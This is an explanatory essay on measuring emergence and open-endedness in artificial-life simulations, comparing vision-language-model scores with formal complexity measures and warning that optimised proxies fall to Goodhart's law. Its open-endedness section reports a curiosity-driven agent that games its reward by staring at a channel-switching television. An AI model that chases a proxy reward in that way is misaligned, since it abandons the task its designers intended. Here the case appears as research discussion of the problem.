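# Scoring emergence and open-endedness with vision-language models, and the Goodhart risk

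## What are emergence and open-endedness, and why does anyone need a score for them?

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in simulations and other artificial systems. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) dates the field to 1987, when Christopher Langton brought several disciplines together to study life as it could be as well as life as it is. Researchers build small artificial worlds from simple parts, run them, and look for behaviour that resembles living things. Many of these worlds are dull because they freeze, die out or dissolve into noise. Since 2024, some researchers have used vision-language models, AI models that learn from images and text together, to score each world on how interesting it looks. It is still uncertain how well these scores match human judgement, especially when a computer search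 tries to maximise them.

### Substrates

Researchers use the word substrate for a family of simulations that share a form and differ in their parameters. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, describe one member of such a family by a set of parameters θ, which fixes the distribution of starting states, the step rule that turns each state into the next, and the rendering function that draws a state as an image. The rendering can look like a detail, but a vision model receives nothing else. Five substrates recur in this research:

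- The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of live and dead cells in which a dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives when two or three are. Life-like cellular automata keep the grid and the counting but allow any other choice of numbers.
- Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, made the Game of Life continuous: a cell holds any value from 0 to 1 and changes a little at each step, in response to a weighted average over a wide disc of neighbours.
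- For Boids, Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, simulated birds that steer by three rules, which are to avoid hitting nearby flockmates, to match their velocity and to stay close to them.
- Particle Life grew out of a system that Ventrella, in *Clusters*, describes, in which coloured dots attract or repel one another according to the pair of colours involved, so that six colours need 36 settings.
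- In neural cellular automata a neural network takes the place of the hand-written local rule, and Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, describe one that learns to grow any chosen structure from a single cell.

### Emergence

Emergence is organised large-scale behaviour that arises from simple local rules and is hard to predict from them. The standard small example is the glider in the Game of Life, a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. It keeps moving across the grid unless something blocks it, even though the rule is based on neighbour counts and contains nothing about motion or objects.

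People agree less on a definition of emergence than on examples of it. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), there is no single accepted definition, but any claim of emergence needs at least a coarser, shorter description of the system that still predicts what happens. The glider meets this requirement because anyone who knows that it moves one cell diagonally every four steps can predict its position 400 steps from now without counting neighbours.

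Other accounts start from surprise, which Zwirn (2023) reports in *Explaining Emergence* has led some people to call emergence subjective. Zwirn disagrees, and defends a definition based on how hard it is to get from the local rules to the global behaviour, with no reference to an observer. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) also treats emergence as a measurable physical phenomenon, and includes temperature and magnetism as examples. If emergence lies wholly in the system, a formula applied to the system's states ought to detect it, but if it lies partly in the observer, a score also needs some model of the observer, and a vision-language model is a candidate.

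On either view, the person who picks the rules usually cannot foresee the result. In one version of Clusters, each colour of dot reacts to the others after a delay of zero to five time steps, and Ventrella found it almost impossible to predict the resulting patterns from the delays. A person or a program therefore has to run a setting and look at the result to learn what it does.

### Open-endedness and its observer

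Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing things that are new and interesting to an observer. Biological evolution is the standard example. A simulation can show emergence without open-endedness. A glider on an empty grid, for example, is emergent, but it does nothing new after the first eight steps.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the observer part of a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be images, scientific papers or strategies in a game. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ predicts the one that will arrive at a later time $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable. Novelty is the condition

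$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, there would always be harder-to-predict artifacts still to come. Learnability means that the more artifacts the observer has studied, the better it can predict later ones.

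Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. If the television shows static, the observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, and after that, later frames are no harder to predict, on average, than earlier ones. The static then fails the novelty condition, even though no two frames are alike. If someone keeps switching the set to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help predict the next one, so learnability fails. The papers of a good research lab can meet both conditions for a student in the field. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the work from each stage makes the next easier to predict.

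Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. In another illustration by the same group, a system designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can't learn from them, an engineering student finds them new and learns from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them at once and finds nothing new. The observer defines what is "interesting" through the error measure, by deciding which features of an artifact are worth predicting, and the formulas contain no separate term for it. The observer must fix this measure without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise it could discard the system's artifacts and judge its own inventions instead.

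Taken literally, the conditions must hold forever, but no simulation runs forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns an ever wider range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, and whose novelty levels off after about a month of training. Cellular automata have a hard limit too. Eppstein (2009) points out in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* that a pattern that cannot leave a box of $n$ cells passes through at most $2^n$ states before it repeats. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, that limit is $2^{4096}$ states, far more than any run could visit, but a claim that a rule is open-ended should still be restricted to the length of the run.

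Researchers still don't agree on a definition of open-endedness. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that a rigorous definition is still missing, and proposes one under which a learner can keep improving only by acquiring information at a rate that does not fall to zero. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) also finds no full consensus, and endorses Stepney and Hickinbotham's view that researchers should study the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of simply trying to quantify it. For anyone who wants a number, the definition by Hughes and colleagues is still the natural place to start, because it includes an observer and a model can play that role. They suggest collecting judgements from people, as the image-breeding website Picbreeder did, or asking a large language model to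 judge novelty and learnability.

### Too many worlds to watch

For most of the field's history, the observer was a person at a screen. Reynolds called the success of his simulated flocks "difficult to measure objectively" and gave weight to how many viewers recognised a flock at once. Chan catalogued more than 400 "species" of Lenia pattern in 18 families, many of them found by interactive evolution, in which a person chooses which patterns to breed. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) describes Lenia's structures as hard to find by manual exploration. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work of Kumar and colleagues, says designing the most compelling simulations by hand took months, if not years.

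The standard notation for life-like automata lists the neighbour counts that bring a dead cell to life, then those that keep a live cell alive, so the Game of Life is B3/S23. Each half can include or omit each digit from 0 to 8, which gives $2^{18}$, or 262,144, different rules. At one minute per rule, a viewer would need 182 days without sleep to see them all.

Watching a system run once would not be enough, either. Many of the most interesting patterns in the Game of Life were engineered, and Eppstein explains that nobody could expect to see them arise from a random start. One of them, a device that emits a travelling pattern every 416 steps, has more than 26,000 live cells. A viewer who judged the Game of Life by watching a random start for a minute would see mostly small, static debris.

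And this is a small substrate. The version of Lenia that Kumar and colleagues search has 45 parameters for the dynamics and 3,072 for the starting state. Those values are continuous, so a search cannot try every combination.

Exact criteria can still leave a long list of rules. Eppstein looked for spaceships, which are gliders and other patterns that travel, among the 16,384 rules in which a dead cell comes alive with three live neighbours but never with fewer. At least 10,736 of those rules have spaceships. Enthusiasts have used these patterns to build much of what they have made in the Game of Life, so finding them in a rule is a good sign, but they are too common to pick out the special rules.

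### Two ways to get a score from a model

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. Kumar and colleagues mostly take theirs from CLIP, a model whose training on pictures and accompanying text from the internet pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

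$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 because they differ only in length. The similarity is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3).

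An embedding score is calculated from distances of this kind, without asking the model a question. Baid and colleagues score each frame of a simulation as one minus its highest similarity to any earlier frame, so a frame that closely resembles an earlier one scores near 0. This measures novelty but not learnability, which the definition from Hughes's group also requires, because the calculation doesn't test whether earlier frames help an observer predict later ones. The hope is that a good embedding partly makes up for this by placing different screens of static close together, as a human viewer would see them as alike.

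A model verdict, by contrast, is a rating or choice that a generative model gives when asked to judge images. A researcher might show it frames from two simulations and ask which looks more alive. An embedding score and a verdict can conflict for the same simulation, because the verdict also depends on the wording of the question and on how the model has learned to describe such images. A generative model can also take part in a search without giving verdicts. Baid and colleagues pass a video of each finished simulation to the model Gemma-3, which writes a text description as the target for the next round, and they use CLIP for the scoring.

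### Describing, selecting and Goodhart's law

Researchers sometimes use a model to describe a system they have already chosen. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built on language models act in a simulated world, and an "AI anthropologist" interprets their behaviour after the run ends. A poor interpretation misleads readers but doesn't change the run. Researchers can also use a model to choose the system. ASAL, the search method of Kumar and colleagues, scores every life-like rule and selects those with the highest scores, so the score determines which worlds people see.

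A score can be accurate enough for describing systems but still pick mostly wrong ones when used for selection. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 262,144 life-like rules are interesting, and that a score gives top marks to all of them and, by mistake, to one in every thousand of the rest. The score is right about 99.9% of the rules, but about 262 of the roughly 362 rules with top marks are mistakes. The problem could be worse in a substrate as large as Lenia, where a search has to adjust the parameters step by step to raise the score, because the search can move towards errors that a random sample would almost never contain.

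A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what a researcher cares about. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point in a 1975 article on monetary policy. British school league tables, for example, used the share of pupils who got at least a grade C in their GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, as a proxy for good teaching. Some schools responded by concentrating on pupils at the border between C and D. Extra help for these pupils raises the share but does nothing for those who are sure of an A or far from a C, so the table becomes a poorer guide to the teaching than it was before schools began to aim at it. In a search through artificial worlds, the equivalent of a borderline pupil is a simulation whose images raise the score a lot but give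 a human viewer little more to look at.

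## Why do formal measures of complexity and emergence miss what people mean?

Seth Lloyd's *Measures of Complexity* (2001) listed about 40 formal measures, grouped by whether they measure how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to make, or how organised it is. Ladyman and Wiesner wrote in *Measuring complexity* (2019) that the list was still growing. Doubts about such measures are old. In 1988 the physicist Rolf Landauer praised one proposal as among the remarkably few that were "not conspicuously vacuous", a remark quoted in Cosma Shalizi's annotated bibliography, *Complexity Measures*. Kumar and colleagues justify using vision-language models partly by arguing that formal measures are either impossible to compute or too crude to capture human notions of complexity.

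Formal measures of complexity and emergence have several faults, which need different remedies. Some measures have an exact definition that no program can evaluate, so researchers use estimates. Some give a number only after a researcher has decided which details count. Others give their highest score to something dull, such as television static. This last fault is the worst in a search, because a search looks for the highest score, and neither a faster computer nor a better estimate can fix it.

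### Entropy

Suppose there are three Game of Life grids, each with 64 by 64 cells that are either live or dead. The first is blank, the second has each cell set by a coin flip, and the third holds four gliders and five blocks (two-by-two squares of live cells that never change). Most people would pick the third as the one worth watching.

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits it takes to record the outcome of a random source:

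$$H=-\sum_x p_x\log_2 p_x$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, so the coin-flip grid has 4,096 bits, the maximum for its size. A source that always produces a blank grid has 0 bits. Strictly, entropy is a property of the source, not of a single picture, but people often estimate it from the picture's shares of live and dead cells. The gliders and blocks have 40 live cells in total, just under 1% of the grid, which gives 0.079 bits per cell and about 325 bits for the whole grid.

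Entropy therefore separates a dead world from an active one, but it gives the coin flips the highest score. The shortcut also ignores arrangement. Scattering the same 40 live cells at random would leave the score at 325 bits, and a checkerboard, which is half live, gets the full 4,096. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) makes the same point about strings of symbols, where entropy measures only how evenly the symbols occur. Counting blocks of several cells would lower the checkerboard's score, but the coin flips would still score highest.

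### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then halts. The choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant. Unlike the cell count, it is low for any output with a pattern that a short program can reproduce, such as a checkerboard.

The grid with the gliders also has a fairly short program. Each object needs 12 bits for its position, since $4{,}096=2^{12}$, and one bit to mark it as a glider or a block. A glider needs another 4 bits, because it can travel in four directions and be at any of four stages of its cycle. The total is 133 bits, plus some fixed code to draw the shapes. A grid of coin flips almost never has a program that much shorter than itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard bound by which fewer than one random string in $2^c$ has a program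 at least $c$ bits shorter than the string. The chance that the coin-flip grid has a program even 20 bits shorter is therefore below one in a million.

No program can compute $K$ for every input, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Researchers instead compress the data with a program such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file as an estimate. This estimate can be far too high. For example, a fourth grid can be made with rule 30, a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which a cell's next value is its left neighbour XOR (itself OR its right neighbour). The automaton starts from one live cell and runs for 4,095 steps, and the successive values of the middle cell fill the grid row by row. The result looks like coin flips and gzip can't shorten it, even though a few lines of code can produce it.

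| Grid | Entropy from cell counts | Shortest program | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 bits | very short | very short |
| Four gliders, five blocks | 325 bits | at most 133 bits plus drawing code | short |
| Coin flips | about 4,096 bits | about 4,096 bits | about 4,096 bits or more |
| Rule 30 | about 4,096 bits | a few lines of code | about 4,096 bits or more |

A better compressor might detect the pattern in rule 30's output, but that wouldn't solve the problem in general. Cryptographers build generators that stretch a short key into a long output, and if their standard assumptions hold, no efficient test can distinguish that output from noise.

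Even an exact value of $K$ would do little to distinguish one cellular automaton from another. *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov, 2019) points out that an automaton's rule table, grid size, starting state and number of steps determine its state, and so limit its $K$. Naming a life-like rule takes 18 bits, and naming a step count up to a million takes 20. Any grid that one of the 262,144 life-like rules produces from a single cell within a million steps therefore has a program of about 38 bits plus fixed code, whatever the grid looks like. Compressed file size is meant to estimate $K$ but distinguishes these rules better than $K$ does, and *Compression-based investigation of the dynamical properties of cellular automata and other systems* (2009) uses it to sort automata by their behaviour.

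Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, argue that a measure of complexity should be low for both simple and random objects, and high only for interesting objects that are neither. Rewarding middling compressibility does not achieve this. When Aaronson announced the paper on a blog, a reader proposed scoring a string of $n$ bits by $n/(n-2K)$, with $K$ estimated by gzip. Aaronson replied that the score becomes infinite for a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros, which on the grid would look like static above a blank area.

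### Sophistication and logical depth

Sophistication is an attempt to count only the pattern in an object and leave out the accidents. It splits the description of $x$ in two. The first part is a program that lists a set $S$ to which $x$ belongs, and the second picks $x$ out of the set, which takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. The sophistication of $x$ is the length of the shortest first part that keeps the whole description within a small allowance $c$ of the best possible:

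$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x)=\min_{S\ni x}\{K(S): K(S)+\log_2|S|\le K(x)+c\}$$

For the coin flips, $S$ can be the set of all 64 by 64 grids. A very short program lists that set, so the sophistication is close to zero, as it is for the blank grid. For the gliders and blocks, $S$ can be the set of all grids with four gliders and five blocks, and the first part of the description has to specify the shapes but not their positions. Sophistication therefore ranks this grid above the other two, which is roughly how a person would rank them.

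However, the differences never become large. Aaronson and colleagues show that a short program with random input almost always produces an output of low sophistication, because describing the set of its typical outputs takes little more than describing the program. A simulation with a short rule and a random start is such a program. Sophistication is also uncomputable, and even estimating it requires searching over sets and over descriptions within each set. Finzi and colleagues add that no one can prove, within a given formal system, that any particular string has a sophistication above some constant, which is often no more than a few thousand.

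Charles Bennett's logical depth measures a program's running time instead of its length. The depth of $x$ is the running time of the shortest program that produces it or, in a more stable version, of the fastest program that is nearly as short. Blank grids and coin flips are both shallow, since their programs do little more than print. But the short program for the rule 30 grid has to update millions of cells. Unless a faster program of similar length exists, this grid is the deepest of the four, even though it looks like static.

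Aaronson and colleagues objected to logical depth, which is based on running time, because a short, fast program can draw a visually complex picture, as the Game of Life does. They also knew of no efficient way to estimate logical depth or sophistication.

### The coffee automaton

They instead used a measure they could compute. Aaronson recounts in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the physicist Carroll had asked why the interestingness of a closed system seems to rise and then fall while its entropy only rises. For example, coffee and cream start as two plain layers, then form swirls, and end as a uniform mixture.

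Their simulated cup was a grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped two neighbouring cells with different contents. In a second version, the cream particles moved randomly and independently, and could share a cell. To measure what they called apparent complexity, the researchers replaced each cell with the average of a square around it, rounded the averages to three levels (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip. Averaging makes a thorough mixture look nearly uniform, so noise should get a low score.

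The compressed size rose and fell in both versions. For the independent particles this had to be wrong, because the researchers could prove that the blurred picture always has a short description, of about $\log_2 n+\log_2 t$ bits plus a constant for a grid of side $n$ after $t$ steps. With a side of 100 and ten million steps, that is about 30 bits plus the constant. They attributed the error to rounding. When an average lies close to the boundary between two levels, tiny fluctuations push cells to one side or the other, and encoding these differences makes the file larger. They switched to seven levels and changed any cell within one level of its row's majority value to that value. This flattened the curve for the independent particles but left a bump for the swapping ones, which they published as evidence of real complexity.

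A few days later Brent Werness, a probability theorist, found a serious error. A 2009 theorem by Thomas Liggett implies that apparent complexity stays low in the swapping version too. Aaronson concluded that the bump probably came from border cells that the correction had missed. He wrote that the idea of compressing a blurred picture survived, but that the cup was a bad example. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) still reports a rise and fall in a similar automaton, using a measure based on symmetry. It may depend on the measure whether such a cup passes through a complex phase.

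The size of the blur matters just as much. On the 64 by 64 grids, with the three levels divided at one third and two thirds, no size of square keeps the gliders and removes the noise. With squares of 3 by 3 cells, a glider fills up to five of the nine cells and stays visible, but at least 18% of the coin-flip cells also fall outside the middle level and remain as noise. With squares of 5 by 5, the glider fills only a fifth of the square and is rounded to empty, while about 11% of the coin-flip cells still fall outside the middle level. Squares of 9 by 9 remove nearly all the noise, but they also erase the gliders.

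Aaronson and colleagues worried about this freedom because a blur chosen to suit the human eye might reveal facts about human vision but not about the cup. That is a problem for a physicist, but less of one for someone who wants to predict which simulations people will find interesting, since that depends partly on the habits of human vision.

### Statistical complexity

In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed measuring how much an ideal forecaster has to remember about the past. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. Statistical complexity is the entropy of these states:

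$$C_\mu=-\sum_\sigma p(\sigma)\log_2 p(\sigma)$$

A run of coin flips has a single causal state, because no history helps to predict the next flip, so $C_\mu=0$. A constant sequence also gets 0. If a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a fair coin flip decides what follows a 0, the forecaster has to remember the last symbol. That symbol is 0 two thirds of the time, so $C_\mu$ is 0.92 bits. The measure is therefore low for both order and noise, without any blurring.

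A dull system can still get a high value. If a sequence repeats every $p$ symbols, the forecaster has to remember the position in the cycle, which takes $\log_2 p$ bits. A recording of 4,096 coin flips played on a loop will usually get 12 bits, far more than the sequence with the partly predictable rule.

Light-cone complexity, a related measure that Aaronson and colleagues attribute to Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, has the same problem on a grid. It is the mutual information between the cells that could have influenced a given cell and the cells it can influence. Aaronson and colleagues point out that it stays high in a fully mixed cup if only one particle moves at each step, because the recent past and the near future are then almost the same random pattern. A frozen grid of coin flips is the extreme case. The nine cells one step back have the same values as the nine cells one step ahead,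 so they share 9 bits, the maximum for nine binary cells.

### Assembly theory

Assembly theory began as a way to find signs of life in chemical samples. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts, when pieces already built can be reused. Masierak (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index*, builds the string 01010 in three joins: 0 and 1 make 01, 01 and 0 make 010, and 01 and 010 make 01010. The longer string 01010101 also takes three, because each join can double the length.

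A random string has few pieces worth reusing, so its index is high. The theory allows for this by counting copies. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, define the Assembly of a collection of $N$ objects, in which object $i$ has index $a_i$ and occurs $n_i$ times, as

$$A=\sum_i e^{a_i}\,\frac{n_i-1}{N}$$

An object that occurs only once adds nothing to the score, so a single coin-flip grid gets 0, while many identical gliders score above 0. Kempes and colleagues conjecture that only evolution and selection produce many copies of objects with a high assembly index. They report that molecules with an index above 15 have so far been found only in samples from living things.

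Critics deny that the index is new. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) describes it as a form of Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) cites a correlation of 0.874 between the index and one such method, LZW, on molecules. Its authors, Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues, argue that molecular length alone explains how the index separates organic from inorganic compounds.

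Kempes and colleagues reply with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters equally often, so they have the same entropy, but the first takes four joins and the second five. For a long run of a single letter, the number of LZW steps grows with the square root of the run's length, while the number of joins grows only with the logarithm of the length. They also offer a proof that computing the index is NP-complete, so no fast exact method exists unless P = NP. Masierak reports that this proof was flawed and gives another, by showing that a string's index equals the size of the smallest grammar of a certain simple kind that generates the string.

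That result partly supports both sides. The index differs from LZW and from entropy, and *Assembly Spaces* (2026) uses an LZ method only to get a quick lower bound. But finding the smallest grammar is a classic compression problem, so the critics were right, for strings, to call the index a measure of compression.

For someone scoring simulations, the argument over novelty matters less than which patterns score high. *AssemblyCA* applies the index and the copy count to patterns in cellular automata, as a benchmark for open-endedness. Suppose someone fills an 8 by 8 tile by coin flips and covers the 64 by 64 grid with 64 copies of it. The tile takes many more joins than a glider, and the score grows exponentially with the index, so the tiled grid easily outscores a grid of gliders. A supporter could fairly answer that something must have copied the tile and that the theory exists to detect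 such copying, but a viewer would still see only a random tile repeated across the grid.

### Causal emergence

The measures so far concern complexity. Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence addresses emergence directly, by asking whether a coarse description of a system can have stronger links between cause and effect than the detailed one. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, describes the original version, which put a system into each of its $n$ states equally often and calculated the effective information:

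$$EI=(\text{determinism}-\text{degeneracy})\times\log_2 n$$

Determinism is 1 when each state has a single possible successor and 0 when the next state is random. Degeneracy is 0 when all successors are equally common and rises as different states lead to the same successor.

In a system of four states, A, B and C jump at random among themselves, each equally likely next, while D always stays at D. Determinism is 0.41 and degeneracy is 0, so the effective information is 0.81 bits. If A, B and C count as one state, the system has two states that never change, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. The extra 0.19 bits are the causal emergence. This captures one thing people do mean by emergence, that a coarse description can be more reliable than a detailed one.

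The 2025 version drops the factor $\log_2 n$ and adds up the gains over a series of increasingly coarse descriptions, up to a maximum of 1. But a very dull system comes close to this maximum. Suppose one cell of the 64 by 64 grid keeps its value forever and coin flips reset the other 4,095 at every step, so that a viewer would see static with one stuck pixel. At full detail the score is 1/4,096. A description that records only the fixed cell scores 1, so the gain is 4,095/4,096, or 0.9998.

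Causal emergence is zero for some systems with obvious large-scale behaviour. Hoel notes that it vanishes when every state has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor. Critters, a reversible cellular automaton with gliders, meets that condition, so it gets the same score as a grid on which nothing ever changes.

The score is also hard to calculate. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states, and the grid has $2^{4096}$ states, so Hoel relies on shortcuts for large systems. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) also reports the objection that no evidence favours giving every state equal weight. On the grid, equal weight means nearly all the states in the average look random. Hoel answers that the newer version also finds gains under other weightings.

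Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, start from prediction. A large-scale feature $V$ is emergent if it carries information about the future that the parts, taken separately, do not. In its simplest form, their practical test asks whether

$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_j I(X^j_t;V_{t+1})$$

is above zero, where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another and $X^j$ is the state of part $j$. They applied the test to particles colliding in the Game of Life, with the type of particle as $V$, and the system passed. But someone had to know about the particles before choosing that feature, and nobody has this knowledge about a rule that no one has watched.

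Static can also pass the test. Suppose the whole grid changes at random at every step, except that the number of live cells stays even if it began even and odd if it began odd. If both kinds of start are equally likely, this parity predicts its own next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information, while no single cell carries any information about that value. So $\Psi=1$, although no viewer could tell the grid from ordinary noise.

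*Software in the natural world* (2024) narrows the choice of feature by looking for coarse descriptions that are self-contained, just as a computer's software can be understood without its circuitry. Hoel replies that this shows a description is valid, but not that it adds anything. For example, lumping all states into one gives a perfectly self-contained description in which nothing happens.

### A precise measure of one property

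Defenders of formal measures can answer that no one meant a single number to cover everything people find interesting. In the discussion under the blog post, Aaronson said that "complexity" is an overloaded word for several fairly clear but different things. Ladyman and Wiesner offer their survey as a tool kit for measuring separate features of complex systems. Kempes and colleagues likewise say that assembly theory was never meant to approximate Kolmogorov complexity. On this view, the coin-flip grid doesn't count against entropy, which correctly measures how unpredictable the grid is.

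The reply is right about description. A researcher can use compressed size to discard frozen worlds, or a count of copies to find worlds in which something reproduces. Formulas can even come close to human taste. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) says that a score devised by Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov, which uses neural networks to estimate how easily a compressed representation of an automaton can be learned, correlated well with a user study of interesting automata. But agreement on the automata in such a study doesn't show what would happen if a search maximized the score, and the examples of static and wallpaper all lie at or near a maximum.

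Finzi and colleagues have proposed a newer formula that includes an observer with limited computing time. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, they choose the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and the expected number of encoding bits is the data's time-bounded entropy. Output from a cryptographic generator then counts as almost pure noise, even though a short program produces it. In the Game of Life, an observer without the time to simulate every cell can benefit from learning how gliders and other objects behave, and this knowledge counts as structure.

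To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and track how its errors fall. They judge the measure by whether networks trained on high-scoring data do better on other tasks, not by whether a person would want to keep watching. The network starts from random weights and learns only from the data under test, whereas a human viewer already knows what animals, plants and machines look like.

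## How have researchers measured open-endedness by formula, and how are the formulas satisfied cheaply?

Open-endedness concerns a system's history, so a formula for it has to count the new things that appear over a run. Researchers must first decide what counts as a thing and how much it has to differ from earlier things to be new. Most formulas also need a filter, because random change constantly produces new things. These choices can allow a dull system to score well, and researchers have deliberately built some that do.

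### Distance to the nearest neighbours

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described novelty search, a form of artificial evolution that ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, which come from the current population and an archive of past candidates:

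$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The researcher chooses $k$, the rule for adding to the archive and, most importantly, the distance. In one experiment, simulated robots had to reach the end of a maze, and the distance between two robots depended only on where they finished. When Lehman and Stanley rewarded robots for getting close to the goal, the search ran into dead ends and solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39. But when they opened the maze's outer wall, novelty search rarely succeeded, because robots could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside.

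Static has the same effect on a grid of 64 by 64 cells if distance is the number of cells that differ. Two grids of coin flips differ in about 2,048 cells, and a new one will almost certainly differ from each of a thousand earlier ones in more than 1,900. Two grids with 40 live cells each, such as the gliders and blocks in the earlier example, can differ in at most 80. Static therefore scores more than 20 times as high, and it keeps scoring high as more grids are generated. A distance that compares only the share of live cells would be near zero between any two grids of static, but it would ignore how the cells are arranged, as the entropy estimate does.

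A description of behaviour can also allow things that its designer thought impossible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field by Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, describes a search by Antoine Cully's team for different ways a six-legged robot could walk. The team described each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and expected that the robot could not walk without using its feet. But the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The surprise was welcome, but it shows that a few numbers may only loosely specify the behaviour a researcher has in mind.

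### The noisy television

A curiosity reward replaces the hand-written distance with the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. Rewarding larger errors should draw the agent towards things it doesn't yet understand. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent couldn't predict the next picture, so it could collect reward by staying in front of the television and changing channels. It learned to reach the goal much more slowly as a result.

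The definition from Hughes and colleagues avoids this problem because static fails its novelty condition. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of its size. This also gives an agent little reward for watching static, because watching longer doesn't improve its predictions. But the agent can still get a lot of reward for learning trivia. For example, an agent that memorises a telephone directory makes progress on every page, and a program can keep generating new pages of invented names and numbers.

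### Evolutionary activity and its shadow

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard dealt with noise by counting only what survives. They divide an evolving system into components, which may be genes, individuals or species. The activity $a_i(t)$ of component $i$ is the number of time steps for which it has existed, and it drops to zero if the component dies out. With $D(t)$ as the number of components present at time $t$, the two main statistics are total activity and new activity:

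$$A_{\mathrm{cum}}(t)=\sum_i a_i(t),\qquad A_{\mathrm{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\,a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1}a_i(t)$$

The lower limit $a_0$ should exclude components that may have survived by luck, and the upper limit $a_1$ should exclude those that are no longer new. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) sorts systems into three classes, in which adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. To be classed as unbounded, a system needs total activity that keeps growing and new activity that stays above zero. Growth in the total is not enough, because even an unchanging collection of components gains total activity forever. For example, if three genes have existed for 10, 4 and 1 steps, the total is 15. If nothing changes, it rises to 18 after one step and 21 after two.

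Researchers run a neutral shadow alongside the real system to find out how long a component would survive by luck alone. The shadow has the same births and deaths at the same times, but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. The lower limit $a_0$ is roughly the age at which survival becomes more likely in the real system than in the shadow.

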